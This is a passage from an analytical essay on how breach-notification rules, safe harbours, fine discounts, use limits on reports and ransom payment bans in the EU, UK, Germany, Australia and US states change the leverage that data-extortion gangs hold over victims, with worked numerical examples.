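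This is weaker than a true safe harbour, since the department must consider the evidence but need not reduce the penalty. In 2022 the department said that an organisation must show that it had actively and consistently used the practices, and that adopting them on paper was not enough. A clinic that bought a policy template the week after an attack would therefore get no credit for it.

In the worked example, hiding the breach stops being worthwhile once the firm has only about a 36% chance of a full safe harbour. But that firm had weak security, so its chance is probably lower. Safe harbours mostly remove leverage over companies with strong security, where gangs had little real leverage to begin with. Their value is in getting more companies to strengthen their security before an attack, and no published study appears to have measured whether Ohio's law or the health amendment has done so.

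### The encryption exemption

Many state notification laws contain an older protection, which Murciano-Goroff also calls a safe harbour. A company need not tell the people affected if the stolen data was encrypted. This rewards one specific measure, encryption, and there is evidence for this one.

The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011). State laws that exempted encrypted data led hospitals to encrypt more. Miller and Tucker then used the differences between state laws to isolate the effect of encryption. Hospitals don't choose their state's law, so those that encrypted because of it make a fairer test than those that encrypted because they were worried about security.

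Miller and Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses, and losses through insider fraud and missing computer equipment rose. They note that encryption doesn't stop insiders and works only if the hospital also manages its data carefully. Staff may also have taken less care of laptops they believed were safe.

The result is worse for encryption than it first appears, because a hospital that loses encrypted records does not have to disclose the loss. That exemption alone should have reduced the number of publicised losses, even if data protection had not improved. However, the study predates data extortion, in which a gang breaks into the network, and that is a different problem from a lost laptop.

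Encryption protects companies from extortion gangs less often than the exemption implies. Software decrypts records for any logged-in employee, so an attacker with that employee's password can read them. The hackers who breached Uber found the access key to its storage in the company's code. If a gang can't decrypt the data, it has nothing to publish and the company usually has nothing to report, so the gang has no leverage.

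The exemption causes trouble when the company can't tell whether the attackers also took the key. As in the worked example, doubt about the duty to report helps the gang. Kesari found the largest fall in identity theft under state laws that close this gap by covering encrypted data stolen along with its key. A company that relies on the exemption also decides for itself whether it applies, and the people affected never learn of the decision. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep an internal record of unreported breaches, which the regulator can ask to see.

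### Discounts for reporting

The GDPR sets no fixed reduction in fines for reporting a breach. Article 83 requires regulators to consider how they learned of an infringement, including whether the company told them, but they have mostly chosen not to reward reports that the law requires. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2017, merely fulfilling the duty to notify can't count in a company's favour, and the ICO took the same position against Capita.

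There is a reasonable argument against reducing penalties for victims who report. Reporting is often a legal duty, and people don't expect a discount on a parking fine because they paid their taxes. A regulator can also encourage reporting by increasing the penalty for failing to report.

But a frightened board will find a discount on a fine it expects more convincing than a penalty it has a 70% chance of never paying. The board also has to know about the discount during the first three days. If the regulator gives 30% off at its own discretion, and the board thinks it has a 50% chance of getting the discount, the expected fine for reporting is €0.85m and the gang still has €0.10m of leverage. A published, automatic discount would remove that leverage.

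The only evidence on this point is indirect. According to Murciano-Goroff, Sullivan and Maniff found that state laws that capped the civil penalty for a breach were more effective at reducing identity theft. Murciano-Goroff suggests that a cap may lead companies to tell customers about breaches sooner but might also weaken the incentive to prevent them. Kesari's results contradicted Sullivan and Maniff's on two other features of the laws, so the finding about caps is a reason to test discounts but not much more.

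A discount on the fine preserves accountability better than the other two protections. A careless company still pays most of the fine, the regulator keeps all its evidence, and the people affected are still warned and can sue. The drawback is that companies that would have reported anyway also pay less.

### Germany's limit on breach notices

Section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows the authorities to use a breach notice in fine proceedings against the company that sent it only if the company agrees. This covers notices to the regulator and to the people affected, and a matching rule covers criminal proceedings. The idea comes from the right not to incriminate oneself, since a state that compels a company to describe its own failure should not then use the description as proof.

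The rule's reach is disputed. On a narrow reading it covers only the notice, so the regulator may still ask questions, carry out inspections and use what it finds. On a broad reading it also bars evidence that the regulator would not have looked for without the notice. Some lawyers doubt that Germany could limit GDPR fines this way, since the GDPR applies directly and leaves national parliaments little room to change its rules.

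An early case shows that a narrow limit may give victims little protection. In 2018 the chat service Knuddels reported to the regulator of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, that hackers had stolen data on about 330,000 users. The regulator found that Knuddels had stored passwords in plain text and fined it €20,000. According to the regulator's announcement, it learned of the plain-text storage because the company had been open about its failings. Knuddels' cooperation also helped to keep the fine low, but did not prevent it.

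A narrow limit does little to reduce the reward for silence, but it also gives the gang little leverage. If the regulator can get the facts by asking for them, the gang gains little from having a copy. A broad limit would produce the outcome in the last row of the table. No study appears to have measured whether the rule makes German companies more likely to report.

### Australia's protected reports

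Australia has gone much further. Data thefts from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022 each involved about 10 million people's records. *Cyber Security Bill 2024* (Ferris, Brew and McGovern, 2024), a briefing for the Australian parliament, describes how these thefts pushed the government to act. The government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* created two kinds of protected report.

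Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 covers both compulsory and voluntary reports. Since 30 May 2025, a business with annual turnover of at least A$3m, or one responsible for critical infrastructure, has had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*. A victim of a significant incident can also voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response, and the Act restricts what the coordinator may do with the information.

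Agencies that hold a payment report may use it to help the victim, to respond to the incident or for intelligence work. They must not use it to investigate or take enforcement action over the victim's breaches of civil law, such as privacy law. They may use it to investigate crimes, which could include paying a group under sanctions. Even then, the report is not admissible as evidence against the victim, except in matters such as lying in the report.

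The limits leave a large gap because they cover the report but not the same facts obtained another way. Ferris and colleagues give the examples of a subpoena and a freedom of information request. The Act also leaves out information that is already lawfully public. A gang that posts the files or sends them to the privacy regulator gets round the protection entirely. So the Australian limit gives companies a reason to talk to the cyber agencies, but it also makes the gang's own evidence more valuable.

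A worse side effect is that the government could know about a theft of customer records while the customers do not. If a company pays, reports the payment as the Act requires and never tells the privacy regulator about the stolen records, it breaks the Privacy Act. But that violation is civil, so the agencies that hold the payment report appear to be barred from using it to enforce the duty to notify. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that receives the reports, promotes this discretion. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency told victims that it "is not a regulator" and shares nothing without their consent.

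The Business Council of Australia worried that passing a report between agencies might undermine legal privilege, the rule that keeps a company's confidential legal advice out of court. The Act says that reporting a payment doesn't affect a claim of privilege, but the council wanted it to say explicitly that later sharing of the report doesn't either.

iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) counted 94 reported payments in the first eight months, 19 of them from critical infrastructure. That shows that some companies will admit to paying under these terms. It can't show how many stayed silent, and the department expects the number to rise as more companies learn about the duty. The maximum fine for not reporting is A$19,800, less than 1% of turnover for the smallest company covered, so the threat of punishment probably isn't what makes them comply.

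A use limit takes evidence away from enforcers, and publishing lessons from incidents is one way to make up for that. The Act created a Cyber Incident Review Board to study major incidents without assigning blame. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the minister had yet to appoint any members.

### Reports from American critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in 16 sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but the requirement is not yet in effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting on 10 November. The review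 can take up to 90 days, until 30 December.

The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title already protects companies that report to CISA. It forbids federal, state and local governments to regulate or punish a company with information obtained "solely through reporting directly to" the agency. Nobody may use the report, or drafts made only to prepare it, as evidence in any court, and nobody can sue a company merely for having reported. The public can't get the report through freedom of information requests.

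Most of these protections hold up well against the objection that they weaken accountability, because the statute doesn't shield the underlying records. Claimants lose the report as a convenient summary, but they can still demand server logs, audit warnings and emails that the company didn't create just for the report.

The word "solely" limits how much the rule can reduce an extortionist's leverage. A hospital that loses patient records must also notify the health department and its patients, and those notices carry no such protection. CIRCIA therefore barely changes the leverage over a typical data extortion victim. It matters more to a pipeline company that lost engineering files and was not required to notify anyone else.

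Companies have asked CISA to accept reports they already make to other agencies, to avoid duplication. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) notes that the proposed rule did not name any existing report that would qualify. Companies may not have noticed that the use limit does not apply if they report only to their regulator, because the regulator then gets the information directly from them.

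CIRCIA cleverly rewards silent companies for cooperating when asked. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it first asks the company about it. Under the U.S. Code, a company that answers keeps all the protections of a normal report. If it gives no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena and may pass what it learns that way to regulators and prosecutors.

A company can hide an incident and hope that CISA never hears of it. If CISA finds out and asks about it, the company can answer within three days on the same terms as one that reported at once. In effect, there is no penalty for the initial concealment. Congress could fix this by giving late answers weaker protection than prompt reports.

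### Keeping the fine and removing the reward for silence

A legislature can meet Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting without lowering the fine that careless companies pay. In the worked example, it could set the ordinary fine at €1.43m, reduce it by 30% for prompt reporting, and add a concealment penalty of €1.9m. A company that reports would then pay €1.0m, which is also the expected cost of concealment.

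Several details decide whether this works in practice:

- Companies should get safe-harbour credit only if they also reported on time. Otherwise the credit lowers the cost of a hidden breach too, and part of the benefit goes to companies that bought silence.
- The discount should survive evidence from the attacker. If a company told the regulator everything it knew, the gang's copy of the files should not cost it the 30%. A company that held back an audit report should lose the discount, and can avoid that by handing the report over.
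- A use limit should cover the wording of the report and leave the facts open, as CIRCIA does for court evidence. Staff can then write frankly on the first day without drafting for a future judge, and the regulator can still ask for the logs.
- No use limit should block enforcement of the duty to notify. An agency that learns of a secret theft should be able to make the company warn the people affected, even if it can't use the report to fine the company for weak security.

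If a call to a cyber agency could lead to a compulsory breach notice, some companies would stop calling, and the agencies use such calls to warn other potential victims. Australia has judged that keeping companies talking to the agencies matters more than the notices that could result. That may be right for an attack on a power station, but it seems wrong for a stolen database of medical records, where the people who most need a warning are the patients.

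### Threats that no protection reaches

A national law protects a company only from that nation's authorities. An Australian payment report has no special status with a French regulator, and Germany's rule doesn't bind British regulators. These protections also do little about unrelated offences, such as the tax evasion in the worked example. They don't stop customers from leaving or gangs from harassing executives.

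Lawsuits are the largest remaining threat. Ohio-style laws protect companies from some of them, but a company with customers in forty states can be sued in courts that don't apply Ohio law. American class actions are also becoming more common, and Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) reports that lawyers no longer pursue only companies that lost millions of records.

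The gang may have real leverage here, because in some American courts publication of people's data gives them the right to sue. Covington traces this issue to the U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Suppose a class action would cost a company €2m, but would have a 50% chance of being dismissed if the data stayed unpublished. Stopping publication would then be worth €1m to the company, four times the penalty leverage in the worked example, if the gang keeps its word.

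Shielding companies from claims by the people affected would reduce extortionists' leverage but leave those people worse off. Courts could instead follow England's Court of Appeal, whose approach removes the reward for paying extortionists but exposes companies to more claims.

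## Changing the deadline, the threshold and the audience for breach notices

Discounts and use limits change the consequences of reporting a breach for the victim. Lawmakers can also change when a report is due, which breaches require one, and who reads it. The European Union is negotiating new rules on breach notices, and American banking groups have petitioned the SEC to repeal its requirement that companies tell investors about breaches.

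### Deciding before the facts are in

In the first days after a theft, the attacker knows which files it copied, but the victim usually doesn't. Dan Whitehead, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that in major attacks some core facts often stay unclear for days, weeks or even months. A 72-hour deadline therefore forces the victim to decide while the attacker still knows the most about the theft.

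A gang can exploit that by supplying the missing facts itself. This is why the Kennedys lawyers told Insurance Business that an AI-written legal report can cause both premature notices and missed deadlines.

The harm from an early mistake depends on who gets the notice. A breached company can correct a report to a regulator, because the GDPR lets it send the facts in phases, but it can't take back a letter to a patient. The Kennedys lawyers told Snape that notifying people before the company knows whose data was affected is among the most significant mistakes, since those people immediately ask what the thieves took. Troutman (2024), another law firm, warns that a company without forensic evidence may feel compelled to notify too many people and alarm them unnecessarily.

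Some claims of theft are entirely false. Brian Hengesbaugh of Baker McKenzie (in *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage*) describes companies that received an extortion note, saw their name on a leak site and then learned, by talking to the gang, that its sample files belonged to somebody else. Other samples looked right at first but appeared to be AI-generated, in formats the company had never used. A short deadline may push victims to talk to the gang, because asking for a sample can be the quickest way to learn what was taken.

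Hengesbaugh also thinks a vague early notice can harm business customers, because it may start their own legal deadlines before they can do anything useful. Blackbaud is the counterexample, since its notice was both late and wrong.

Insurance Business advises victims to write down their reasoning as they decide, since regulators and courts tend to judge the decision as well as the outcome. A dated note explaining why the company disbelieved the gang takes little effort and helps whether or not the gang was telling the truth.

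Each kind of notice also takes something different away from the gang.

| Who gets the notice | What the gang can no longer sell | What it can still threaten | Cost of a mistaken early notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, in confidence | Silence towards that regulator | To publish the files or tell anyone else | Low, since the victim can correct it |
| The people affected | Silence towards them and, in practice, towards regulators and the press | To publish the files | High, since letters can't be recalled |
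| Investors, through a public filing | Silence towards anyone | To publish the files | High, since shares may move on wrong facts |

A confidential notice is enough to end the leverage that comes from hiding the breach. But it doesn't help the people affected, and it doesn't always stay confidential, because some American states publish the reports they receive.

### What the EU is proposing

In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to LexBlog (2025), companies would file one report to satisfy several laws, through an entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The package would also extend the GDPR's deadline for breach notices from 72 to 96 hours and raise the threshold for notifying the regulator.

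The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They accepted the 96-hour deadline and revisited which breaches companies must report (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). They rejected a single EU entry point in favour of one in each country (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

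None of these proposed changes is law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its position, which it had not done by late October. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) warns that a company that adopts the 96-hour deadline now could report late.

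### Breaches that nobody would hear about

Today a company must tell the regulator about a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposal, the company would have to report a breach only if it were likely to put people at high risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls this a significant change and notes that the new threshold would match the existing one for telling the people affected.

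Because the two thresholds differ, companies must currently report some breaches to the regulator but not to the people affected. Under the proposal, they would not have to tell anyone outside the company about those breaches. The proposal would also change what happens when a company is in doubt. It should report under the present rule, but would not have to under the new one.

Suppose a gang steals a firm's customer list and order histories, which fall in this middle group. The fine for weak security would be €0.2m, with €0.3m more for concealment. Under the present rule, the firm would be fined €0.2m if it reported the breach. If it paid the gang and hid the breach, its expected fine would be 30% of €0.5m, or €0.15m, so the gang has €0.05m of leverage.

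Without a duty to report, a firm that refuses to pay can lawfully stay silent. The gang then publishes the list, and the regulator has a 90% chance of finding out, so the expected fine is €0.18m. Paying cuts that chance to 30% and the expected fine to €0.06m. The difference of €0.12m is the gang's leverage, more than twice what it is with a duty to report, and a firm that pays breaks no notification rule.

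The effect is the opposite for a firm so obscure that publication raises the chance of discovery only from 30% to 35%. The attacker's leverage over such a firm is small, and it falls from €0.025m to €0.01m because the concealment penalty no longer applies.

A larger problem is that the gang's conduct could determine whether a breach meets the threshold. Publishing a customer list might turn a moderate risk into a high one. A company that has paid will be tempted to argue that the gang's promise to delete the files made a high risk unlikely, which is easier to argue than that the promise removed the risk. Under British guidance, payment is already not a valid reason to avoid reporting. EU lawmakers could add the same rule to the new threshold.

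Most extortion cases would probably still meet the higher threshold. A criminal threatening to publish medical records or identity documents poses a high risk on any sensible reading. The notices no longer required would mostly concern minor mishaps.

This is presumably why the privacy regulators favour the change. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists the joint opinion of February 2026, in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. According to Bright Defense, they expected the change to reduce paperwork considerably without weakening protection.

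European regulators receive hundreds of notices a day, so receiving fewer would reduce their workload. If they used the time saved to find more hidden breaches, victims would have less reason to pay gangs for silence. But governments could just as easily respond by cutting regulators' staff.

Kesari's American results on exemptions for low-risk breaches favour a higher threshold, but they also show that the duty to tell a regulator, which the EU would narrow, was among the most useful. The Commission proposed the package without an impact assessment, and many governments complained about this, according to *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the Cypriot presidency of the Council of the EU.

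European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, recommended rejecting most of the GDPR changes that remained in an early draft (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). On the separate duty to tell people how a company uses their data, it wants openness to remain the default and companies to have to prove that any exemption applies. The same principle would suit breach notices. A company that decided a theft was below the threshold would have to record its reasons and show them to the regulator on request.

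Business groups complain of the opposite. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise accuses the Council of backing away from simplification. That criticism concerns the GDPR changes in general, and on breach notices the Council has since moved towards the business position by accepting the longer deadline.

### One more day

The Council kept the 72-hour deadline in its first three drafts. The presidency reasoned that if companies had to report only the most dangerous breaches, regulators should hear of them quickly. In June 2026 the Council switched to 96 hours because several governments wanted a more ambitious text. The presidency's original reasoning still holds, since the breaches had not changed.

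The extra day slightly helps and slightly harms victims of extortion. They have longer to report on time, and a late report would strengthen the gang's position, but the gang also has a fourth day to press them to pay for its silence. Interlock's 72-hour ultimatum would expire a day before the legal deadline, so a victim could see whether the gang published the data and still report on time. A gang that noticed this could prolong the negotiations.

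Many victims would gain no time. The UK's deadline would remain 72 hours, and Bright Defense points out that the EU's cybersecurity laws would keep their own reporting periods. If the core facts take weeks to establish, an extra 24 hours won't be enough.

Shortening the first report would help more than extending its deadline. The European Data Protection Board adopted a common template for breach notices in June 2026 and consulted on it until August. If the template required only the company's name, a contact and confirmation of an intrusion on the first day, a victim could end the secrecy before it understood the breach.

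### One portal or many

A victim that has reported a breach to one authority but not another still has a secret to protect. Commission slides presented to the Council of the EU in December 2025 describe organisations reporting the same event to different authorities, in different countries, on different templates. The Commission worries that this discourages reporting and takes effort away from dealing with the attack.

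A single filing would close several of these gaps. The Council's national entry points would close fewer, though governments would try to make their systems work together and ENISA would write open-source software for them. More than a dozen governments, including Germany's and France's, backed national entry points in June, Pisonero reported for Agence Europe. Under the Commission's version, companies would not have to use the portal until 18 to 24 months after the law took effect.

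Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) expects even the single portal to have limited impact, because some duties would fall outside it. Hickman adds that filing a notice exposes many businesses to parallel enforcement by regulators in several countries.

This second problem matters more for leverage. Suppose a second regulator would add €0.2m to the fine in the worked example. Reporting then costs €1.2m and hiding has an expected cost of €0.81m (30% of €2.7m), so the leverage rises from €0.25m to €0.39m. An agreement that only one authority may fine a company for the same facts would prevent this increase, but easier forms wouldn't.

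### Telling investors

The SEC rule is nearly the opposite of confidential reporting, because it requires a listed company to disclose an incident publicly within days of judging it material. Hengesbaugh, writing in November 2026, treats the rule as still in force.

Once a company has filed a public disclosure, a gang can no longer charge it for keeping the breach secret. Paying before filing doesn't remove the duty to disclose. A listed company that pays and hides a material incident therefore adds a securities violation to its other risks, so the gang's silence is worth less to it.

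The rule also gives gangs another authority to threaten victims with, as ALPHV did to MeridianLink. Because the deadline starts only when the company judges the breach to be material, a gang can press for a quick payment before then. Executives who have just paid a ransom may find it easy to conclude that the breach was minor.

An honest filing can also help the gang bargain. In the negotiation model by Ryan and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know how much the victim values its data. A public statement that the incident is material suggests that the value is high, which probably gives the attacker a reason to hold out for more.

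The 0.6% fall in share price that Romanosky and colleagues cite would take $30m off the value of a company worth $5bn, far more than a typical ransom. A brief loss of this kind isn't a penalty, but an executive paid in shares might take it into account.

Hengesbaugh suggests that the surge in attacks may have changed what counts as material, and that an incident investors would have cared about a few years ago might no longer qualify. This is only partly persuasive. Investors may be less shocked by a breach when every competitor has had one, but a loss of a tenth of a year's profit is as large as it was before. If companies adopt the looser reading, more of them will be unsure whether they have to report a breach, which strengthens the gang's leverage.

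ALPHV's complaint supports the banks' case for repeal, because without the rule a gang could not report a company for breaking it. But repeal would change little when thieves take personal data, because state laws would still require notice. It would matter most when they take product designs or source code, because a listed company might then have no obligation to tell anyone. Repeal would remove the threat of an SEC penalty and the legal obstacle to buying the thieves' silence, but shareholders would lose information about the breach.

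Banks have a better case for repeal than most companies, because they could hardly hide a breach from their supervisors. But this supports an exception more than repeal. The SEC could give extra time to any company that had promptly and confidentially reported the breach to a supervisor. The delay would put investors at a disadvantage, because they would trade without the news while insiders had it, so the company would have to bar its executives from dealing in its shares.

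### A report whenever there is a demand

The EU could keep its higher threshold for lost letters and misdirected emails and still require a confidential report whenever someone demands money over stolen personal data. In the customer-list example, this would lower the gang's leverage from €0.12m back to €0.05m.

The extra paperwork would be modest. GuidePoint's latest quarterly count implies that leak sites list about 11,000 victims a year. Even if all of them were European, and allowing for victims that paid and so were never listed, they would amount to less than a tenth of the notices European regulators already receive.

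Such a duty should apply only once the company has confirmed an intrusion, or gangs could flood regulators with reports of thefts that never happened. The report also can't replace a warning to the people affected. American health law allows 60 days for that warning, which is enough time to find out whose records were stolen, but a patient whose files are already for sale needs to hear much sooner.

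## Banning or reporting ransom payments

A duty to report every ransom demand would reveal the breach to the authorities before the victim paid. Lawmakers can also ban ransom payments or require victims to report them. A gang that threatens to report a breach earns money only if the victim can pay. A victim that must report its payment can't keep the breach secret from the authorities by paying.

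Rules on payment fall into three groups:

- A ban forbids the victim to pay.
- A check before payment makes the victim tell the government that it intends to pay, then wait while officials decide whether to block the payment.
- A notice after payment lets the victim pay but gives it a short time to tell the government.

Britain also considered requiring notice before a ransom payment, with no power to block the payment. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) compares this to the way governments handle kidnappings and concludes that notice alone would change little.

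If the victim obeys, any of these rules ends the leverage that comes from hiding the breach, as long as the authority that can impose the fine learns of it. Australia's payment reports mostly can't be used to impose fines. Only a ban also stops a victim that has reported the breach from paying to keep the stolen data from being published.

### New York's written explanation

Since December 2023, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the companies it supervises, including banks and insurers, to report an extortion payment within 24 hours of making it. Within 30 days, the company must also explain in writing why the payment was necessary, what alternatives it considered and how it checked that it wasn't breaking sanctions. The rule applies to any extortion payment connected with a cyber incident, so it covers payments over data theft without encryption.

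The explanation probably matters more than the 24-hour notice, because it is hardest to give for payments made out of fear of a fine. A bank with locked systems can write that its backups failed, but a bank that paid because it feared a fine would have to tell the regulator that could fine it why it expected the payment to help.

But the rule covers companies that could hardly hide a large breach from their supervisors anyway, and no published study appears to have measured whether they now pay ransoms less often.

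### Britain's three proposals

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, consulted on three measures between January and April 2025. The first would ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and transport companies. The second would require a check before anyone else could pay, and the third would require victims to report attacks within 72 hours. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports the consultation's results.

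| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure | 72% | 23% |
| Check before payment, for everyone else | 47% | 44% |
| Mandatory incident reports, for everyone | 63% | 28% |

About 230 people and organisations answered these questions. The Home Office warns that they were self-selected and don't represent the country, so the figures are more useful for showing who disagreed. While 64% of individuals supported the check, only 36% of organisations did, and they would have had to use it. The ban was supported by 82% of respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, compared with 69% of others. Public sector and infrastructure respondents may have welcomed not having to decide for themselves whether to pay.

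Under the proposed check, officials could have blocked a payment that might reach criminals under sanctions or break the law on terrorist finance. Otherwise the victim would have decided whether to pay, and the government would never have formally approved a payment. Respondents asked how long officials would take, which is a fair worry when a ransom deadline is running.

On 3 December 2026 the government announced a narrower package in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), which keeps the ban and limits mandatory reporting to medium and large businesses. Martin (2026) points out in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that neither the announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament mentioned the pre-payment check. Victims outside the ban would instead disclose a payment after making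 it, within 24 hours according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to publish the details in its National Cyber Action Plan in the week after 5 December and to legislate through the National Security Bill. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will include data-only extortion and that organisations that break it will face fines.

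Dropping the check removes officials' one chance to speak to a frightened board before it pays. The Home Office had already seen that ransomware groups note the size of the ICO's fines when they make demands. An official could have given a board facing a gang's legal report the information it needed, that a fine was unlikely and that paying would earn no credit with the ICO.

The 72-hour incident report might create the same opportunity, but a gang can set a shorter deadline. The Home Office expected criminals to adjust their demands to whatever reporting period the law set.

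It is also unclear whether the payment notice will apply to small firms. CircleID describes it as applying to organisations outside the ban, while Martin describes the new regime as applying only to medium and large ones. Exempting small firms would leave out the private companies that find it easiest to keep a breach secret.

### Who the British ban would cover

The ban would reduce penalty leverage least in the public sector, where there is little of it. The ICO typically doesn't fine public bodies, and government policy already bars them from paying ransoms with central government money. Most of the change would be for private infrastructure companies. The Home Office estimates that there are 26,668 of these, but it had no strict definition of them and assumed that they make up 1% of private organisations.

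Suppliers such as Advanced and Capita are a larger gap in the ban. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted it to cover companies that supply public bodies and critical infrastructure, but the government promised only to explore the idea. If a gang stole patients' records from a software supplier outside the ban, it could still demand money from the supplier, even though the hospital that collected the records couldn't pay.

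The government will notify the infrastructure operators covered by the ban but, for security reasons, won't publish a list of them. Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is on the list, and got no reply.

Secrecy may accidentally benefit telecoms suppliers outside the ban, because they could tell a gang that they weren't allowed to pay and the gang would find this hard to disprove. This claim would be less convincing to a gang whose AI had read all the stolen files and found no letter from the government.

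### North Carolina and Florida

In November 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to ban ransom payments by public bodies. The ban covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and public universities. The statute, quoted in *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won’t Help*, forbids them to pay or communicate with an attacker who encrypts data and then offers to decrypt it for a ransom.

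On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover gangs that copy files without encrypting them, although CPO Magazine calls this unclear. A North Carolina school could apparently pay a gang not to publish its pupils' records but couldn't pay one to unlock its computers, even though only the second payment would get lessons running again.

Florida followed in 2022, after several of its cities paid six-figure ransoms, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Its law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to "pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand" and gives them 12 hours to report an attack. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* notes that the law doesn't appear to forbid talking to the attacker or to cover school districts or universities.

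A Florida agency can therefore still ask a gang for a sample of the stolen files.

There is little evidence on whether these bans work. Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022 and that none of them paid. That was more than in 2021 but below the peak of 17 in 2020. Comparing six months with the whole of 2020 makes the ban look more effective, because the same pace over a full year would be 20 attacks.

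The numbers are too small to show that the ban failed, either. Attacks were rising across the country, and the same law required public bodies to report them, so the state may have counted more of the attacks that were already happening. The finding that nobody paid is also uncertain, because a school that had paid unlawfully would be unlikely to tell the state.

The ban also had little room to reduce payments. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) cites data collected by Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, showing that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. No published study appears to have compared North Carolina's public bodies with similar ones in states without a ban. Such a study is feasible because local governments disclose far more than companies do.

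Brett Callow, then at the security firm Emsisoft, told The Record that gangs had a reason to keep attacking states with payment bans, since stopping would encourage other states to pass them. That would require gangs to act together, because a gang that attacks victims who can't pay spends its own effort for no ransom, while its rivals share the benefit. Attacks more likely continue because gangs break into whatever systems they find open and check who owns them afterwards.

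### A second secret to sell

Liska also made the most serious objection to bans. He imagined a school that pays a gang to protect its pupils' records. The school pays through an incident response firm, so the state's books show only the firm's monthly fee. The gang then threatens to reveal the payment unless the school pays again, with the transaction and the negotiation messages as proof.

If a victim pays a ransom despite a ban, the gang can threaten to reveal the payment as well as the breach. It will always have evidence of the payment because it received the money.

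In the worked example, a firm that has paid and hidden the breach would owe €1.5m if it reported late, compared with an expected €0.75m (30% of €2.5m) if it stayed silent. A gang that returns for more money therefore has €0.75m of leverage even without any rule on payments.

Suppose there is also a €1.0m penalty for paying, and any regulator who discovers the breach also discovers the payment. Coming forward then costs €2.5m, while staying silent has an expected cost of €1.05m (30% of €3.5m). The gang's leverage rises to €1.45m.

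The same penalty has the opposite effect on a firm that hasn't paid yet. Paying and hiding the breach would cost it an expected €1.05m, while refusing and reporting would still cost €1.0m. The table shows both effects in millions of euros.

| Penalty for paying | Leverage before any payment | Leverage after a secret payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.45 |
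| 2.0 | −0.35 | 2.15 |

In this example, each extra €1m of penalty reduces the attacker's leverage by €0.3m before payment and increases it by €0.7m afterwards. A penalty above about €0.83m makes the first payment for silence pointless.

So Liska is right about victims that have already paid, but a victim that thinks ahead would treat the danger he describes as another reason to refuse. In Proofpoint's survey, 37% of organisations that paid later faced a second demand. Suppose the firm expects the same odds, and expects a second demand to make it hand over half of the gang's leverage. Without a ban, this risk takes about €0.14m off the €0.25m the firm hoped to save by paying. With the €1.0m penalty, paying already loses money, and the risk adds about €0.27m to the expected loss.

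The objection applies fully to victims that pay for other reasons. A hospital with locked systems may pay because patients are in danger, and then have the payment itself to hide. The same goes for a board that pays in a panic, or one that learns only after paying that the ban covers it.

A payment ban can give a gang leverage even over a firm that reported its breach on time. Suppose the firm then quietly pays to keep its files off the internet, which it would have no need to hide if payments were legal. If the penalty for paying is €1.0m and the authorities have a 30% chance of discovering the payment on their own, the firm's expected penalty is €0.3m. The gang can threaten to report the payment, which would raise that to €1.0m, so the ban gives it €0.7m of leverage.

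Personal liability would make matters worse, because an executive who could be prosecuted for the first payment would probably also decide whether to make the second one with the company's money. In the British consultation, 31% of respondents thought criminal penalties were appropriate for breaking the ban.

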